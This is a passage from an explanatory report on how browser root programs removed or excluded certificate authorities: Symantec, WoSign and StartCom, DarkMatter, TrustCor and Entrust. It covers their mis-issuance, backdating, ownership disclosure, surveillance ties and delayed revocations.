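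Symantec said that its quality-assurance staff had created it while testing a product. Symantec's *Test Certificates Incident Final Report* (2015) describes an audit of more than 100,000 test certificates going back to 1995, which found 23 that staff had issued improperly. Six were for Google, seven were for the browser maker Opera, and ten were for three unnamed organisations. Symantec added that the certificates had never left its test systems and that its testing tool had destroyed the private keys.

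The audit had missed many certificates. Sleevi (2015), writing for Google in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, explained that his team found several more in a few minutes using only the CT logs. Symantec reopened its investigation on 8 October, and four days later it reported another 164 certificates for 76 domain owners and 2,548 for unregistered domains. (Sleevi gives 2,458, so one of the figures probably has two digits swapped.) The Forum's rules had allowed certificates for unregistered domains until April 2014, and Symantec had failed to update its testing policy when the rules changed.

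Certificates for domains that nobody owned put few people at risk. Sleevi was more worried that a CA could audit itself after a warning and still not know the size of the problem. Google therefore required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016, not only the EV ones. It also asked for an outside audit to check, among other things, whether employees could have obtained the private keys. Mozilla later concluded that employees would have had access to the keys, which is hard to reconcile with Symantec's account of the tool.

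Symantec dismissed three employees and tightened its rules on test certificates, but it treated the problem as misuse of an internal tool. It later told Mozilla that it had not given new training to its outside partners because they could not use that tool. One of those partners had issued improper test certificates before June 2012 and began doing so again in mid-2016.

### Partners that issued on their own

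On 19 January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, reported about 270 suspicious certificates from several CAs, which he had found by searching the CT logs for words such as "test" and "example". Kathleen Wilson copied his findings about Symantec into Mozilla's bug tracker. Four certificates were for example.com, which belongs to ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names. ICANN told Ayer it had not authorised them. Two others each covered test.com and ten similar names, most of which had different owners. In some certificates, the applicant's organisation and location fields contained only "1" or "12".

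Symantec traced 127 of the certificates to CrossCert, a Korean registration authority. It suspended CrossCert's access that day and, the day after, revoked the 31 certificates that were still valid. *Symantec Response T* (Medin, 2017) gives the company's account. Symantec had authorised four partners, CrossCert, Certisign, Certsuperior and Certisur, to carry out every step themselves, from checking the applicant to issuing the certificate. The attacker on Comodo exploited the same sort of delegated power in 2011, but here a partner's own staff misused it.

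Symantec's system had flagged CrossCert's requests as suspicious. But partners could clear such flags themselves, and CrossCert's managers had told staff to clear them for certificates used in testing. Medin wrote that the system was set to be cautious and that most flags were false alarms, so clearing one was routine. Nobody at Symantec reviewed the records of cleared flags. The company did rescan each day's new certificates, but only for faults in the certificates themselves, such as a short key or an excessive lifetime. The scan could not detect whether anyone had checked who owned the domain.

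Symantec relied on the partners' own audits for that. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, which lists the company's failures and its replies, records how poor some of these audits were.

- CrossCert had cut the number of issuing CAs in its audit to save money, and its auditor, the Korean arm of Ernst & Young, did not mention this in its report.
- Certsuperior's auditors found badly trained staff, an insecure network and untrusted people with access to issuance. Its earlier audits had come from an unlicensed auditor.
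- Certisur seems never to have had an audit against the Baseline Requirements.

Only Certisign's audits looked to be in order, and its latest was overdue.

Medin argued that the clean audit could not have caught the 127 certificates, because CrossCert had issued all of them before June 2012 or after June 2016 and the audit covered a year in between. That is fair to the auditor, but it doesn't help Symantec much, because a partner checked only by an annual audit can break the rules for months before anyone is due to look.

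Symantec had also let some large customers run intermediates on their own premises, under a programme called GeoRoot. One of them, the Italian bank UniCredit, repeatedly issued certificates that broke the rules and never produced an adequate audit. Symantec told the bank to stop issuing certificates, but revoked its intermediate only after it issued another in October 2016. Since 2009 Symantec had also cross-signed part of the US government's own certificate system, which meant browsers could accept certificates from CAs that nobody had audited. When an outsider raised this in February 2016, another CA, IdenTrust, revoked a similar cross-signature within about a week, while Symantec let its own run until it expired that July.

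Mozilla struck out two of the catalogue's 17 entries for lack of evidence and judged several others minor. It also conceded that it had received Symantec's qualified audits without objecting, and so could not reasonably act on those alone. It thought Symantec had responded quickly once the CrossCert problem came out, but it found Symantec's supervision before that inadequate and attributed the absence of a similar scandal at the other partners to luck.

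### Thirty thousand or 127

On 23 March 2017 Sleevi proposed on a Chromium mailing list that Chrome should gradually stop trusting Symantec's existing certificates. He wrote that the number of mis-issued certificates had grown from an initial 127 to at least 30,000. Symantec rejected this the next day in a statement reproduced in Bernoff's *Symantec deserves a certificate for shouting about Google*. It insisted on "127 certificates – not 30,000", said that no consumer had been harmed, and complained that Google had singled it out when Ayer had found faulty certificates from several CAs.

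Symantec told Mozilla how many active certificates each partner had issued: 10,603 from CrossCert, 13,521 from Certisign, 4,430 from Certsuperior and 2,935 from Certisur. The total, 31,489, is almost certainly the source of Google's "at least 30,000". That figure counts certificates that depended on partners Symantec had not properly supervised, while the figure of 127 counts certificates that somebody had examined and found to be wrong.

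Google's number is far too high on the evidence if mis-issuance means giving a certificate to someone with no right to the domain, since nobody showed that most of the partners' certificates were of this kind. The number is easier to defend if mis-issuance means any breach of the rules, because CrossCert's records were too incomplete to confirm that its staff had made the required checks, and the rules require those records. This argument is weaker for the other three partners, whose certificates Symantec said had shown no problems. But Symantec's 127 is surely too low, because Ayer searched for telltale words and would have missed a certificate with a plausible company name and an unchecked domain. Google could more easily have defended the claim that nobody could vouch for 30,000 certificates.

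Under the Baseline Requirements, a CA had to revoke a certificate within 24 hours of learning that it broke the rules. Symantec closed the partner programme but refused to revoke everything the partners had issued. It promised to validate CrossCert's certificates again from scratch and to review the other partners' records, although those records were themselves in doubt. Medin argued that revocation disrupts customers and should be reserved for clear security risks. Sleevi asked him which clause of the Requirements allowed this, and whether Symantec believed it could ignore rules it disagreed with. Medin's point has some merit, since suddenly revoking 30,000 certificates would have hurt many owners who had done nothing wrong. But common rules can't bind CAs if each CA may decide which breaches count.

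### Why Google did not propose immediate removal

Sleevi said in his March proposal (reproduced in full in Markham, 2017, *Final Decision by Google on Symantec*) that Symantec had accounted for more than 30% of valid certificates in January 2015. Its share had fallen since. Firefox's figures showed that 42% of the browser's certificate checks involved Symantec certificates. Sleevi thought this figure greatly overstated the likely damage because it gave extra weight to busy sites, some of which already renewed their certificates automatically.

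He was also cautious because Symantec owned some of the oldest roots on the web, and some old devices recognised few others, so a site that served those devices might have trouble finding a replacement. Sudden removal would also show users so many warnings that they would learn to click past them. If only one browser removed a CA, people would tend to blame that browser, and Google could not tell whether the others would follow, since Apple and Microsoft did not announce such decisions in advance.

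### From the March proposal to the July plan

Sleevi's proposal would have let Symantec go on issuing certificates, but only short-lived ones. Chrome would have limited the total lifetime of each Symantec certificate, from its start date to its expiry, and lowered the limit with almost every release. The limit would have been 33 months in Chrome 59, 27 in Chrome 60, 21 in Chrome 61, 15 in Chrome 62 and nine by Chrome 64, due in January 2018. New certificates would have had to meet the nine-month limit from Chrome 61. Chrome would also have stopped displaying the company names in Symantec's EV certificates for at least a year.

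Symantec told iTnews that it supported shorter certificate lifetimes if they applied to the whole industry (*Symantec slams Google's TLS cert penalty measures*). It met Google several times. *Symantec Responds To Google Distrusting Its Certificates*, in Tom's Hardware, quotes its warning that customers expected "significant business disruption and additional expense". Google's revised plans that spring set an August 2017 date for rejecting the older certificates, but by the time Google announced its final plan on 27 July, the date had moved to April 2018.

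The final plan, from July, was slower than the March proposal but went further. Google dropped the shrinking certificate lifetimes and decided instead to reject every certificate from Symantec's existing systems by October 2018, whatever its age. Until the company had built new systems and regained the browsers' trust, Google would accept new certificates only if an independent CA issued them on Symantec's behalf. The March proposal would have let Symantec keep issuing certificates itself under tighter limits.

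Google explained why it chose April. It had considered Chrome 62, due in October 2017, but thought this would give site owners too little notice. It rejected Chrome 63 and 64 because their final or test versions would come out over the year-end holidays, when many companies freeze changes to their systems. It thought the timing of Chrome 65 was only slightly better.

Markham had proposed 1 December 2017 for Firefox, and he asked Mozilla's mailing list whether to keep that date or match Google's. Alex Gaynor argued for December, writing that four months was long enough to replace a certificate and that a later date would reward Symantec for drawing the process out. Another contributor accused the company of still acting as if it were too big to fail. David Ross pointed out that browsers had removed DigiNotar abruptly without disaster, but Jakob Bohm replied that DigiNotar had mostly served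 one country. Others wanted both browsers to use the same date. J.C. Jones reasoned that Chrome's many users would be exposed until April even if Firefox acted earlier, and that Mozilla would have to spend months explaining why sites worked in Chrome but failed in Firefox. Mozilla settled on May 2018, close to Google's date.

Symantec wanted the dates settled by 31 July so that it could prepare the new arrangement, and it largely got what it wanted. According to Nick Lamb, another contributor, it had also asked Mozilla to keep its roots in the root list that other software copies, even after Firefox stopped accepting them. Markham refused, writing that a root Mozilla no longer trusted would not appear in that list.

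### The sale and the schedule

Symantec chose DigiCert, another American CA, to issue certificates on its behalf, and then decided to sell it the certificate business instead of rebuilding its own systems. According to PortSwigger's *Product-wide ban on Symantec certificates halted after major websites fail to act*, the sale took place in October 2017 for $950 million, partly because of the scrutiny Symantec was under. Google and Mozilla did not soften the plan when the owner changed. DigiCert took over issuance on 1 December 2017. It received so many requests on the first day that some customers' checks were delayed, and Rowley (2017) apologised to them on the company's behalf.

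Chrome then withdrew trust in three steps, which Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* sets out.

- Chrome 65 rejected certificates that Symantec's old systems had issued after 1 December 2017. This affected few sites, because customers could get such certificates only by special agreement with DigiCert, to support old devices.
- Chrome 66, released in April 2018, rejected certificates issued before 1 June 2016.
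- Chrome 70, released in mid-October 2018, rejected all the rest. Google applied this to a small share of users first and extended it to everyone over several weeks.

The June 2016 date was when Symantec had to start logging all its certificates. Anyone could inspect those issued later, but nobody outside the company had a complete record of the earlier ones, so Google judged them the riskiest and started with them. Symantec's most recent known failures came after that date, since the 31 improper CrossCert certificates that were still valid when Ayer reported them dated from December 2016 and January 2017. Starting with the older certificates still makes sense, because Symantec had already revoked the bad certificates that people had found.

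Chrome 66 used the start date in the certificate, whereas Chrome later used the logs' timestamps for Entrust. Backdating was still little use for getting around the rule, because the certificate needed a start date after June 2016, and Chrome required certificates with such dates to be logged.

Chrome and Firefox both exempted from the rejection the intermediates that Apple and Google ran under Symantec's roots through the GeoRoot programme. Firefox recognised these intermediates by their public keys, because some of them shared a key. There was a good argument for the exemption, since Apple and Google issued these certificates themselves and had their own audits, but it also benefited Google, which had led the case against Symantec. Companies could also switch off the rejection in Chrome on their own staff's computers until Google withdrew that option on 1 January 2019.

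Site owners did much of the work. Anyone who replaced an old certificate in 2017 with a new one from Symantec's existing systems met the April deadline but had to replace it again before October. Google warned of this in *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) and suggested using another CA. After the sale, DigiCert's *Our Latest Symantec Distrust Guidance* promised a free replacement that Chrome, Firefox and Apple would all accept.

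### Sites that were not ready

Mozilla and DigiCert measured how many of the top million sites still used certificates that browsers were about to reject. Mozilla's first figure is from Thayer (2018), *Distrust of Symantec TLS Certificates*, and its last is from *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust*. DigiCert's figure is from Rowley (2018), *Majority of Companies Prepared for Upcoming Chrome 70 Distrust*.

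| When measured | Sites not ready | Next release to reject them | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | about 1% | Firefox 60 (May) | Thayer |
| Just before 9 May 2018 | under 0.15% | Firefox 60 (May) | Mozilla |
| 30 July 2018 | 3.5% | Firefox 63 (October) | Mozilla |
| 11 September 2018 | 1–2% | Chrome 70 (October) | Rowley |
| 10 October 2018 | well over 1% | Firefox 63 (October) | Mozilla |

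Most of the unready sites replaced their certificates in the last two months before the first deadline, and in July Mozilla expected the same before the second. But the second step affected many more sites. With less than two weeks left, more than 1% of sites still weren't ready, although their owners had had over a year's notice. Search Security's *Mozilla delays distrust of Symantec TLS certificates, Google doesn't* (2018) put the number at about 13,000. Mozilla thought some owners hadn't heard of the deadline, despite DigiCert's efforts to reach them, and others were waiting until the last moment.

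Mozilla therefore postponed the step from Firefox 63 to Firefox 64, which Search Security expected in December at the earliest. It kept the rejection switched on in Nightly, the test version that tens of thousands of people used. Mozilla acknowledged that the delay added risk but judged that breaking so many sites would be worse for its users. Google went ahead with Chrome 70, so for some weeks a site could fail in Chrome and still open in Firefox. This was the reverse of the mismatch Jones had warned about, and less awkward for Mozilla. The delay probably did little harm, because Chrome was already forcing the remaining owners to act. It might have done more harm if Google had also waited, since owners would have learned that browsers postpone a deadline when enough of them ignore it.

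### Whether size protected Symantec

Symantec's size explains at least part of why its removal took so long. Browser makers removed DigiNotar within about a week of learning of its break-in, while Chrome began its final rejection of Symantec's certificates 37 months after Google's first finding and 21 months after Ayer's report. Part of the difference is that somebody was already using a DigiNotar certificate to attack people, whereas nobody had shown an attack with a Symantec one. But Google also named Symantec's market share as a reason to move gradually. During the delay, users kept relying on certificates whose checks nobody could confirm.

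The slow removal probably also softened the penalty. DigiNotar went bankrupt, whereas Symantec sold its certificate business for $950 million. It might have got more for a business in good standing, but the price suggests that its customers were still worth a great deal after browser makers had decided to reject its roots. A slow removal gives a large CA time to find a buyer, which makes the threat of removal a weaker deterrent for the next one.

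In 2011 ENISA suggested that CAs of Comodo's size might be too large to fail. Symantec was at least as large by the figures available, and browsers still removed it. Removing a CA of that size would be harder if an intruder controlled its signing keys, because a schedule of a year or more would be too slow. Google reserved the right to bring its dates forward if it learned of new risks from Symantec's certificates, but it never had to, so nobody found out how much of the web would have stopped working.

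## WoSign, DarkMatter and TrustCor: exclusion over hidden owners and ties to surveillance

Browser makers removed Symantec because it didn't know what its partners had signed. In three other cases, from 2016 to 2022, browser makers had to decide whether to believe what a CA said about itself. WoSign, a Chinese firm, falsified the dates on certificates and hid its purchase of another CA. Browser makers excluded DarkMatter, from the United Arab Emirates, and TrustCor, registered in Panama, over links to surveillance, although nobody had shown that either had signed a certificate for spying.

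### How WoSign's false dates came to light

On 17 August 2016 GitHub, a code-sharing site, told Google that WoSign had issued a certificate for one of GitHub's domains without permission, according to Whalley (2016), in *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates*. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* traces the problem to a fault in WoSign's free service, which let applicants prove control of one domain and then add any other to the order. In June 2015 an applicant who controlled one personal page at GitHub used it to obtain certificates for the whole of github.com and github.io. WoSign staff revoked those certificates the next day because "github" was on their list of sensitive names, but nobody looked for the cause, and the fault lasted until an unrelated upgrade two months later.

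Mozilla's list of WoSign's problems grew to 13 entries. The most serious concerned SHA-1, a hash function, which condenses a file into a short code of fixed length. The CA signs that code, so if somebody can construct two certificates with the same code, a signature on the harmless one is also valid for the other. SHA-1 had become too weak to rule this out, so the Baseline Requirements banned new SHA-1 certificates from 1 January 2016. Browsers enforced the ban by rejecting SHA-1 certificates with a start date on or after that day. A CA that signed one in 2016 but dated it December 2015 could therefore get browsers to accept it.

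Some payment companies badly wanted such certificates because their old card terminals could not handle anything newer. In February 2016 one of them, Worldpay, openly asked for an exception, and the browser makers reluctantly let Symantec issue eight certificates for it.

*WoSign and StartCom*, Mozilla's report of an investigation that Markham led, explains how certificate dates revealed that WoSign had altered them. One kind of WoSign certificate always expired at the same moment in December 2016. Staff evidently approved these certificates by hand, since nearly all the start times fell within office hours on Chinese working days, with a dip for lunch. But 62 certificates were dated Sunday 20 December 2015, with start times scattered over the full 24 hours. Employees would have had to work around the clock that Sunday to approve a record number, so somebody had probably altered the dates.

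Certificate Transparency proved that six of the 62 certificates were backdated, because they contained SCTs dated 10 to 28 days after their start dates. A CA must obtain an SCT before putting it into a certificate, so a certificate with an SCT from 18 January could not have existed in December. For the other 892 certificates of the same class that WoSign had issued with SCTs, the gap was never more than 51 hours. Three of the six had SCTs from 31 December, when SHA-1 was still allowed. The evidence against the other 56 was circumstantial, but a researcher had strengthened it in July 2016. He changed one setting in an automated service run by StartCom, an Israeli CA, and obtained two new WoSign certificates that used SHA-1 and were dated 20 December 2015.

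In September WoSign blamed software bugs for some of the certificates and said 47 were normal orders. Mozilla's investigators then found two more with the same start date, which StartCom had issued for the Australian payment processor Tyro. One first appeared in the public logs on 8 June 2016, the day after Tyro's previous SHA-1 certificate expired. On 7 October WoSign admitted that it had backdated 64 certificates, some deliberately and some because bugs had triggered the same process, and that its chief executive, Richard Wang, had approved the Tyro certificates (Markham, 2016, *WoSign*).

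### The purchase of StartCom

A CA may legally change owners, but Mozilla's policy required CAs to report the change. *WoSign's Ownership of StartCom* (Markham, 2016) uses public registers to trace how WoSign bought all of StartCom, an Israeli firm. WoSign owned a new company in Hong Kong, which owned a new one in Britain, which acquired StartCom's shares from 15 holders around 1 November 2015. Wang was a director of the Hong Kong and British companies and the sole director of StartCom.

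When Mozilla asked about the relationship between WoSign and StartCom in February 2016, Wang wrote that there had been "no 'Change in legal ownership'", and StartCom's founder described a long-standing business relationship. StartCom made legal threats against a former employee who tried to publicise the matter. The two CAs cast separate votes on seven ballots of the CA/Browser Forum, whose bylaws allow affiliated companies only one vote between them, though none of these votes changed a result. In September, Wang replied that the transaction was unfinished, and WoSign then announced "an equity investment".

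The certificates contradicted the claim that WoSign and StartCom worked independently. The first digit (in base 16) of WoSign's serial numbers was always between 1 and 6, a pattern Mozilla could not explain. StartCom's new certificates began to show the same pattern on 18 December 2015. The days when StartCom issued few certificates also moved from Friday and Saturday, the Israeli weekend, to Saturday and Sunday.

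WoSign suggested that Mozilla restrict it to the Chinese market. Mozilla refused, saying its users in China needed a trustworthy CA as much as anyone else. As part of the sanctions in *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016), Mozilla said it would no longer accept audits from WoSign's auditor, Ernst & Young's Hong Kong firm, which had missed several of the faults.

The root programs acted at different speeds. Apple's store had no WoSign root, but its devices accepted a WoSign intermediate through cross-signatures from StartCom and Comodo. Apple blocked that intermediate but exempted certificates already in the public logs, according to its *Lists of available trusted root certificates in macOS*. Tom's Hardware's *Google Follows Mozilla And Apple In Blocking New WoSign And StartCom Certificates* dates Apple's announcement to 30 September 2016.

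| Root program | Certificates accepted up to | End of all trust |
|---|---|---|
| Apple (WoSign intermediate only) | 19 September 2016, if logged | as they expired |
| Mozilla | 21 October 2016 | Firefox 58, January 2018 |
| Google | 21 October 2016, with further conditions | Chrome 61, September 2017 |
| Microsoft | 26 September 2017 | as they expired |

Mozilla's cutoff relied on certificates' start dates, which WoSign had been caught falsifying, so Mozilla threatened to remove the roots at once if it found any more backdating. Google trusted older certificates only if the CA had logged them or if they belonged to a limited list of known customers' domains, and it shortened that list with successive releases (*Final removal of trust in WoSign and StartCom Certificates*, 2017). Microsoft gave WoSign's customers 11 months more than Mozilla did. Mozilla announced the end of its phase-out in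 *Removing Disabled WoSign and StartCom Certificates from Firefox 58* (2017).

Qihoo 360, the Chinese security company behind both CAs, offered to separate them, replace Wang and run StartCom under new management. Markham was willing to consider this because he thought StartCom had been run fairly well before the sale. Sleevi objected that it would teach CAs to put their risky business in a subsidiary so that only the subsidiary would be punished. Mozilla ultimately treated the two alike, and StartCom's attempt to regain trust failed. *Termination of the certificates business of Startcom* (Tan, 2017) announced that StartCom would stop issuing certificates on 1 January 2018. WoSign could no longer issue trusted certificates from its own roots, but it kept selling certificates. In August 2017 it told customers that its current certificates came from other trusted CAs' roots, according to a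 message in Percy (2017), *Microsoft to remove WoSign and StartCom certificates in Windows 10*.

### DarkMatter

In January 2019 Reuters reported that DarkMatter, a security company based in Abu Dhabi, had supplied staff for Project Raven, a secret hacking operation for an Emirati intelligence agency. Most of the unit were former American intelligence officials. Its targets included human rights activists, journalists and officials of rival governments, according to Packt Hub. Former members of the unit told Reuters that many DarkMatter executives did not know about the operation, which worked from a converted mansion away from the company's headquarters (BusinessWorld, *Firefox maker fears DarkMatter ‘misuse’ of browser for hacking*).

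DarkMatter was then applying to add its own roots to Mozilla's store. It could already sign certificates that browsers accepted, because the CA QuoVadis, by then part of DigiCert, had given it intermediate certificates. On 22 February, *DarkMatter Concerns* (Thayer, 2019) opened a public discussion on Mozilla's behalf. Thayer wrote that Mozilla knew of no direct evidence that DarkMatter had misused a certificate, but that the reports strongly suggested it would. He proposed blocking the intermediates and refusing the roots, under a clause in Mozilla's policy that lets it act on the risk to its users.

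Scott Rea, who ran DarkMatter's certificate business, replied that the company did only defensive work and had logged all its public certificates before the rules required logging. DarkMatter's chief executive denied the allegations in a letter three days after the discussion opened. Several participants found a personal assurance unconvincing after years of press reports.

Within minutes of Thayer's post, Corey Bonnell pointed out that DarkMatter's certificates broke a technical rule. CAs had to put at least 64 random bits in each serial number, partly to make attacks on weak hash functions harder. DarkMatter's serial numbers were 64 bits long, but the first bit was zero in all 23 certificates he examined. If that bit were random, the chance of 23 zeros would be about 1 in 8.4 million. He later found the same zero in all 235 logged DarkMatter certificates issued after the rule took effect.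 The software had probably fixed the first bit to keep the number positive, which left 63 random bits.

This clearly broke the rules but was almost harmless. Other CAs, including Apple and Google, soon found the same fault in their own certificates, and no root program removed them for it. So the fault couldn't be the real reason for excluding DarkMatter, and Mozilla had to decide whether the company's other business was reason enough.

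### Judging the conduct or the owner

During the WoSign dispute, Sleevi had argued for judging CAs only on how they run their certificate business. He observed that people on Mozilla's list regularly raised a country's wiretapping laws or a company's sales of interception equipment, and that Mozilla had generally set these points aside in favour of audits and technical standards. Under such rules, applicants know in advance what they must do, and there is less room for national prejudice. One participant in the DarkMatter thread accused Mozilla of "crystal-ball" reasoning and asked whether it would next refuse CAs with ties to right-wing parties.

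Precedent also favoured DarkMatter. For a time, the private-equity firm Francisco Partners owned both Comodo's certificate business and NSO Group, an Israeli maker of phone spyware. Symantec, while it was still a CA, owned Blue Coat, whose equipment can intercept encrypted traffic. Mozilla had not removed either CA over these ties.

On the other side, even with CT, a CA's misconduct may be nearly impossible to see until the damage is done, because not every program checks for SCTs. An organisation that breaks into journalists' phones for a government also has an obvious use for false certificates. One participant, signing as Alex, tried to give more specific grounds than general unease. He argued that a CA must be honest and DarkMatter had reportedly lied to journalists, and that a company attacking iPhones probably had attacks on Firefox as well.

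Kathleen Wilson, who made the final decision for Mozilla, compared a root program to a person who guarantees somebody else's large loan, has no recourse if the borrower defaults, and so should be very sure of the borrower. She regretted that Mozilla had not applied this reasoning to CNNIC, the Chinese internet registry. Many people had objected to CNNIC's application in 2009 because of its reported role in surveillance, but Mozilla admitted it because it met the written policy. In 2015 somebody used an intermediate certificate under CNNIC's root to intercept traffic.

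CNNIC is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the interception took place at an Egyptian company to which CNNIC had carelessly given the intermediate certificate, and nobody has shown that the Chinese state was involved. The critics were right that CNNIC was a bad risk, but wrong about why. EFF cited a second case, the Swedish telecoms company TeliaSonera. Mozilla considered dropping it in 2013 over accusations that it had helped governments spy, but kept it. By 2019 TeliaSonera had broken various rules, but nobody had produced a certificate it had issued for spying. Two cases are too few to say how well an owner's other business predicts misuse.

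The guarantor argument therefore has to rest on the harm that could come from refusing or accepting a CA. Refusing a new CA does the public little harm, because websites have many others to choose from, while accepting one that turns out to help spies could do great harm to people who never chose it. This supports refusal even if misuse is unlikely. The argument is weaker against a CA that already has many customers, as browser makers found with Symantec.

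On 9 July 2019 Mozilla blocked DarkMatter's intermediates and refused its roots (Schectman and Bing 2019, *Mozilla Blocks UAE Bid to Become an Internet Security Guardian*). Google followed within weeks, citing Mozilla's decision and giving no reasons of its own (Business Recorder, *Google blocks websites certified by DarkMatter, after Reuters reports*). Kathleen Wilson still allowed DarkMatter to sell certificates through an established CA, if that CA kept the private keys and checked the domains itself.

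A comment in the Tor Project's *Distrust DarkMatter Intermediate CAs* called blocking DarkMatter "likely pointless, other than making a political statement", because a company can fairly easily obtain another intermediate under a different name. At the time, over 3,000 subordinate CA certificates chained to Mozilla's roots. The parent CA held the keys for most of them, but Kathleen Wilson agreed that the rest needed closer supervision.

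### TrustCor

DarkMatter had ties to a Gulf state, and TrustCor had ties to a contractor for the United States government. Joel Reardon of the University of Calgary and Serge Egelman of the University of California, Berkeley, had been studying data-collecting code that Measurement Systems, a company registered in Panama, supplied to the makers of Android apps. In November 2022 Reardon told Mozilla's public mailing list that TrustCor, which was also registered in Panama and had three roots in Mozilla's store, had the same corporate officers as Measurement Systems. The Washington Post reported the connection at the same time and linked both companies to Packet Forensics, an Arizona firm that had sold interception services to American agencies. In 2010 Wired had described a Packet Forensics device built to intercept encrypted traffic with false certificates.

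Reardon said he had no evidence that TrustCor had issued a bad certificate. But he reported that its email service, MsgSafe, did not protect messages as advertised, and that a test version of the MsgSafe app contained Measurement Systems' code. The code made the case against TrustCor worse because it linked the two companies through a TrustCor product, not just through shared paperwork.

Rachel McPherson, a TrustCor vice-president, answered Mozilla's questions on the list and denied any wrongdoing. On 30 November Kathleen Wilson concluded that her replies had confirmed Mozilla's concerns, and that a CA could not be so closely tied to a company that distributed malware. Mozilla stopped accepting TrustCor certificates issued after that day. Microsoft chose 1 November as its cutoff, and in December Google announced that Chrome would drop TrustCor's roots in a release due in March 2023.

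### How even the standard is

No root program has written down which ties disqualify a CA, and the programs' decisions do not follow a simple rule. They admit CAs run by governments that also have spy agencies. Judging by Comodo, sharing an investor with a spyware maker does not disqualify a CA either. DarkMatter and TrustCor had closer ties, since reports placed the surveillance work in the same company as the CA or in one with the same officers. But Symantec and Blue Coat were also one company. The best argument for treating Symantec differently is that many employers lawfully use Blue Coat's equipment on their own networks, whereas Reuters linked DarkMatter to attacks on activists. Mozilla did not have to make that argument, because it was already removing Symantec for other reasons.

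The burden of proof also shifted from Mozilla to the certificate authority. Mozilla assembled its evidence against WoSign from logs and company registers, and WoSign could contest each point. The reports against DarkMatter relied partly on unnamed former employees, and DarkMatter could hardly prove that it had never taken part in a secret programme. If Mozilla is a guarantor, the applicant must persuade it, which is defensible for a new root. But Mozilla used the same reasoning to stop trusting intermediates that DarkMatter already held.

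All four main root programs belong to American organisations, which could make them harder on foreign CAs. TrustCor is some evidence against this, because Mozilla acted within about three weeks over its links to an American contractor, after taking more than four months over DarkMatter. But TrustCor was small, and few websites depended on it. Nobody has tested the standard on a large American CA with a sister company that works for an intelligence agency. If browser makers reject a government's root, the government can still tell its citizens to install it by hand, as Kazakhstan and Russia have done.

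### What a CA must disclose about its owners

In 2016 Mozilla required a CA to give notice when ownership or control of its certificates or its operations changed. Mozilla has since made clear that a buyer does not automatically inherit trust. A buyer new to the root program must show that it meets the whole policy, and the acquired roots stay in the program only if a public discussion ends in its favour.

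A rule triggered by a sale would have exposed WoSign to scrutiny in 2015 if the company had reported its purchase of StartCom, but it does much less about ties that have existed all along, which were the problem at DarkMatter and TrustCor. It also depends on honest reporting or on outsiders who check. The records of StartCom's sale were public, but to establish who owned the company, Mozilla had to obtain documents from three countries, some for a fee, and have a Hebrew-speaking lawyer read the Israeli ones.

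## Entrust, 2024: removal for repeated rule-breaking without a breach

Between November 2024 and April 2025, the four main root programs stopped accepting new website certificates from the roots of Entrust, an American security company. Entrust had run a public CA for more than twenty years, and its customers included large banks, airlines and government agencies. The root programs acted because it kept breaking rules and defending the violations, and the worst dispute began over a missing web address. Nobody had broken into its systems or objected to its owners.

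### The field Entrust left out

In 2023 the CA/Browser Forum's extra guidelines for EV certificates required each one to contain the web address of the CA's practice statement, the public document that describes how the CA issues certificates. That year the Forum revised the Baseline Requirements and advised CAs to leave such addresses out, because they made certificates larger and gave ordinary users no useful information. But it did not change the EV guidelines, which CAs still had to follow under the Baseline Requirements. On 11 September 2023 Entrust began issuing EV certificates without the address.

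On 4 March 2024 Ryan Dickson told Entrust that he had found more than ten of these certificates. He worked on Google's root program but was on parental leave and wrote in a personal capacity. Entrust confirmed the error the next day, and on 6 March van Brouwershaven (2024) reported it for the company in Mozilla's bug tracker, under the title *Entrust: EV TLS Certificate cPSuri missing*. He blamed the mismatch between the two documents. When readers asked whether Entrust had stopped issuing the faulty certificates, he said that it had not and did not plan to, and that it would not revoke the 24,819 it had found so far. Entrust had drafted an amendment to the EV guidelines instead.

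Van Brouwershaven asked his critics how the missing address could harm anyone. One replied that harm was not the issue. Another pointed out that Entrust could put the address back until the Forum voted, without interrupting its sales. Mozilla also asked Entrust to stop. On 18 March Dickson, now back at work and writing for Chrome, posted eleven questions, and Entrust corrected its certificates that evening.

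Entrust then repeatedly changed its count of affected certificates. It published a list of 24,246, but an outsider had found at least 25,086 in public data. Its next list had 26,641 entries, 15 of them blank, and a later one had 26,653. Entrust first said the fault did not affect the 15 blank entries, then said it did, which probably explains the final figure of 26,668. The growth from the first count suggests that Entrust issued well over a thousand of these certificates after it knew about the fault, but its counts are too unreliable to confirm this.

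### Ninety-four days to revoke

The Baseline Requirements gave Entrust five days to revoke the certificates. Entrust told customers that it would revoke them on 23 March, then let many of those who objected keep their old certificates for longer. Van Brouwershaven (2024) opened a public record of the delay, *Entrust: Delayed revocation of EV TLS certificates with missing cPSuri*, which covered 944 customer accounts. By 1 May only 55% of the certificates had expired or been revoked. Entrust finished revoking the rest on 6 June, 94 days after Dickson's first message.

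In late May, 8,580 certificates remained, and three customers held 69% of them: JPMorgan Chase (2,798), Delta Air Lines (1,684) and Bank of America (1,446). Entrust said its customers mostly replaced certificates by hand, which involved several departments, and some had frozen changes to their systems for Easter or the end of the quarter.

Mozilla's guidance allowed a CA to delay revocation when acting promptly would cause serious harm, if it justified the delay for each customer. Entrust's spreadsheet listed the same two grounds, significant harm and use in critical infrastructure, for all 8,580 certificates. One contributor looked up some of the names and found development and test servers, several with no public address. Entrust agreed that test servers are not critical infrastructure and admitted that it had not checked its customers' claims.

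### Why a harmless field mattered

Google and Mozilla worried that Entrust could not, or would not, replace certificates quickly. Neither argued that the missing address endangered users. If a thief had stolen the private keys of those banks and airlines, Entrust would have had 24 hours to revoke their certificates. Entrust said it had the technical means to revoke in time and that its customers were the obstacle. Dickson answered that a CA must prepare its customers for revocation in advance, since it is responsible to everyone who uses the web, not only to its customers. Another contributor noted that other CAs had revoked 2.7 million certificates in five days.

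The dispute was also about who decides which rules count. Entrust argued, much as Symantec had in 2017, that CAs should revoke certificates only for clear security risks. If root programs accept this argument, customers who dislike replacing certificates will prefer the most lenient CA, and careful CAs will lose business.

Entrust was probably right that the field was useless and that replacing 26,668 certificates would be a lot of work for its customers. It could have acted on both points within the rules by restoring the address, proposing its amendment and giving proper reasons for each delay, but it kept breaking the rule while trying to change it.

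### Promises made in 2020

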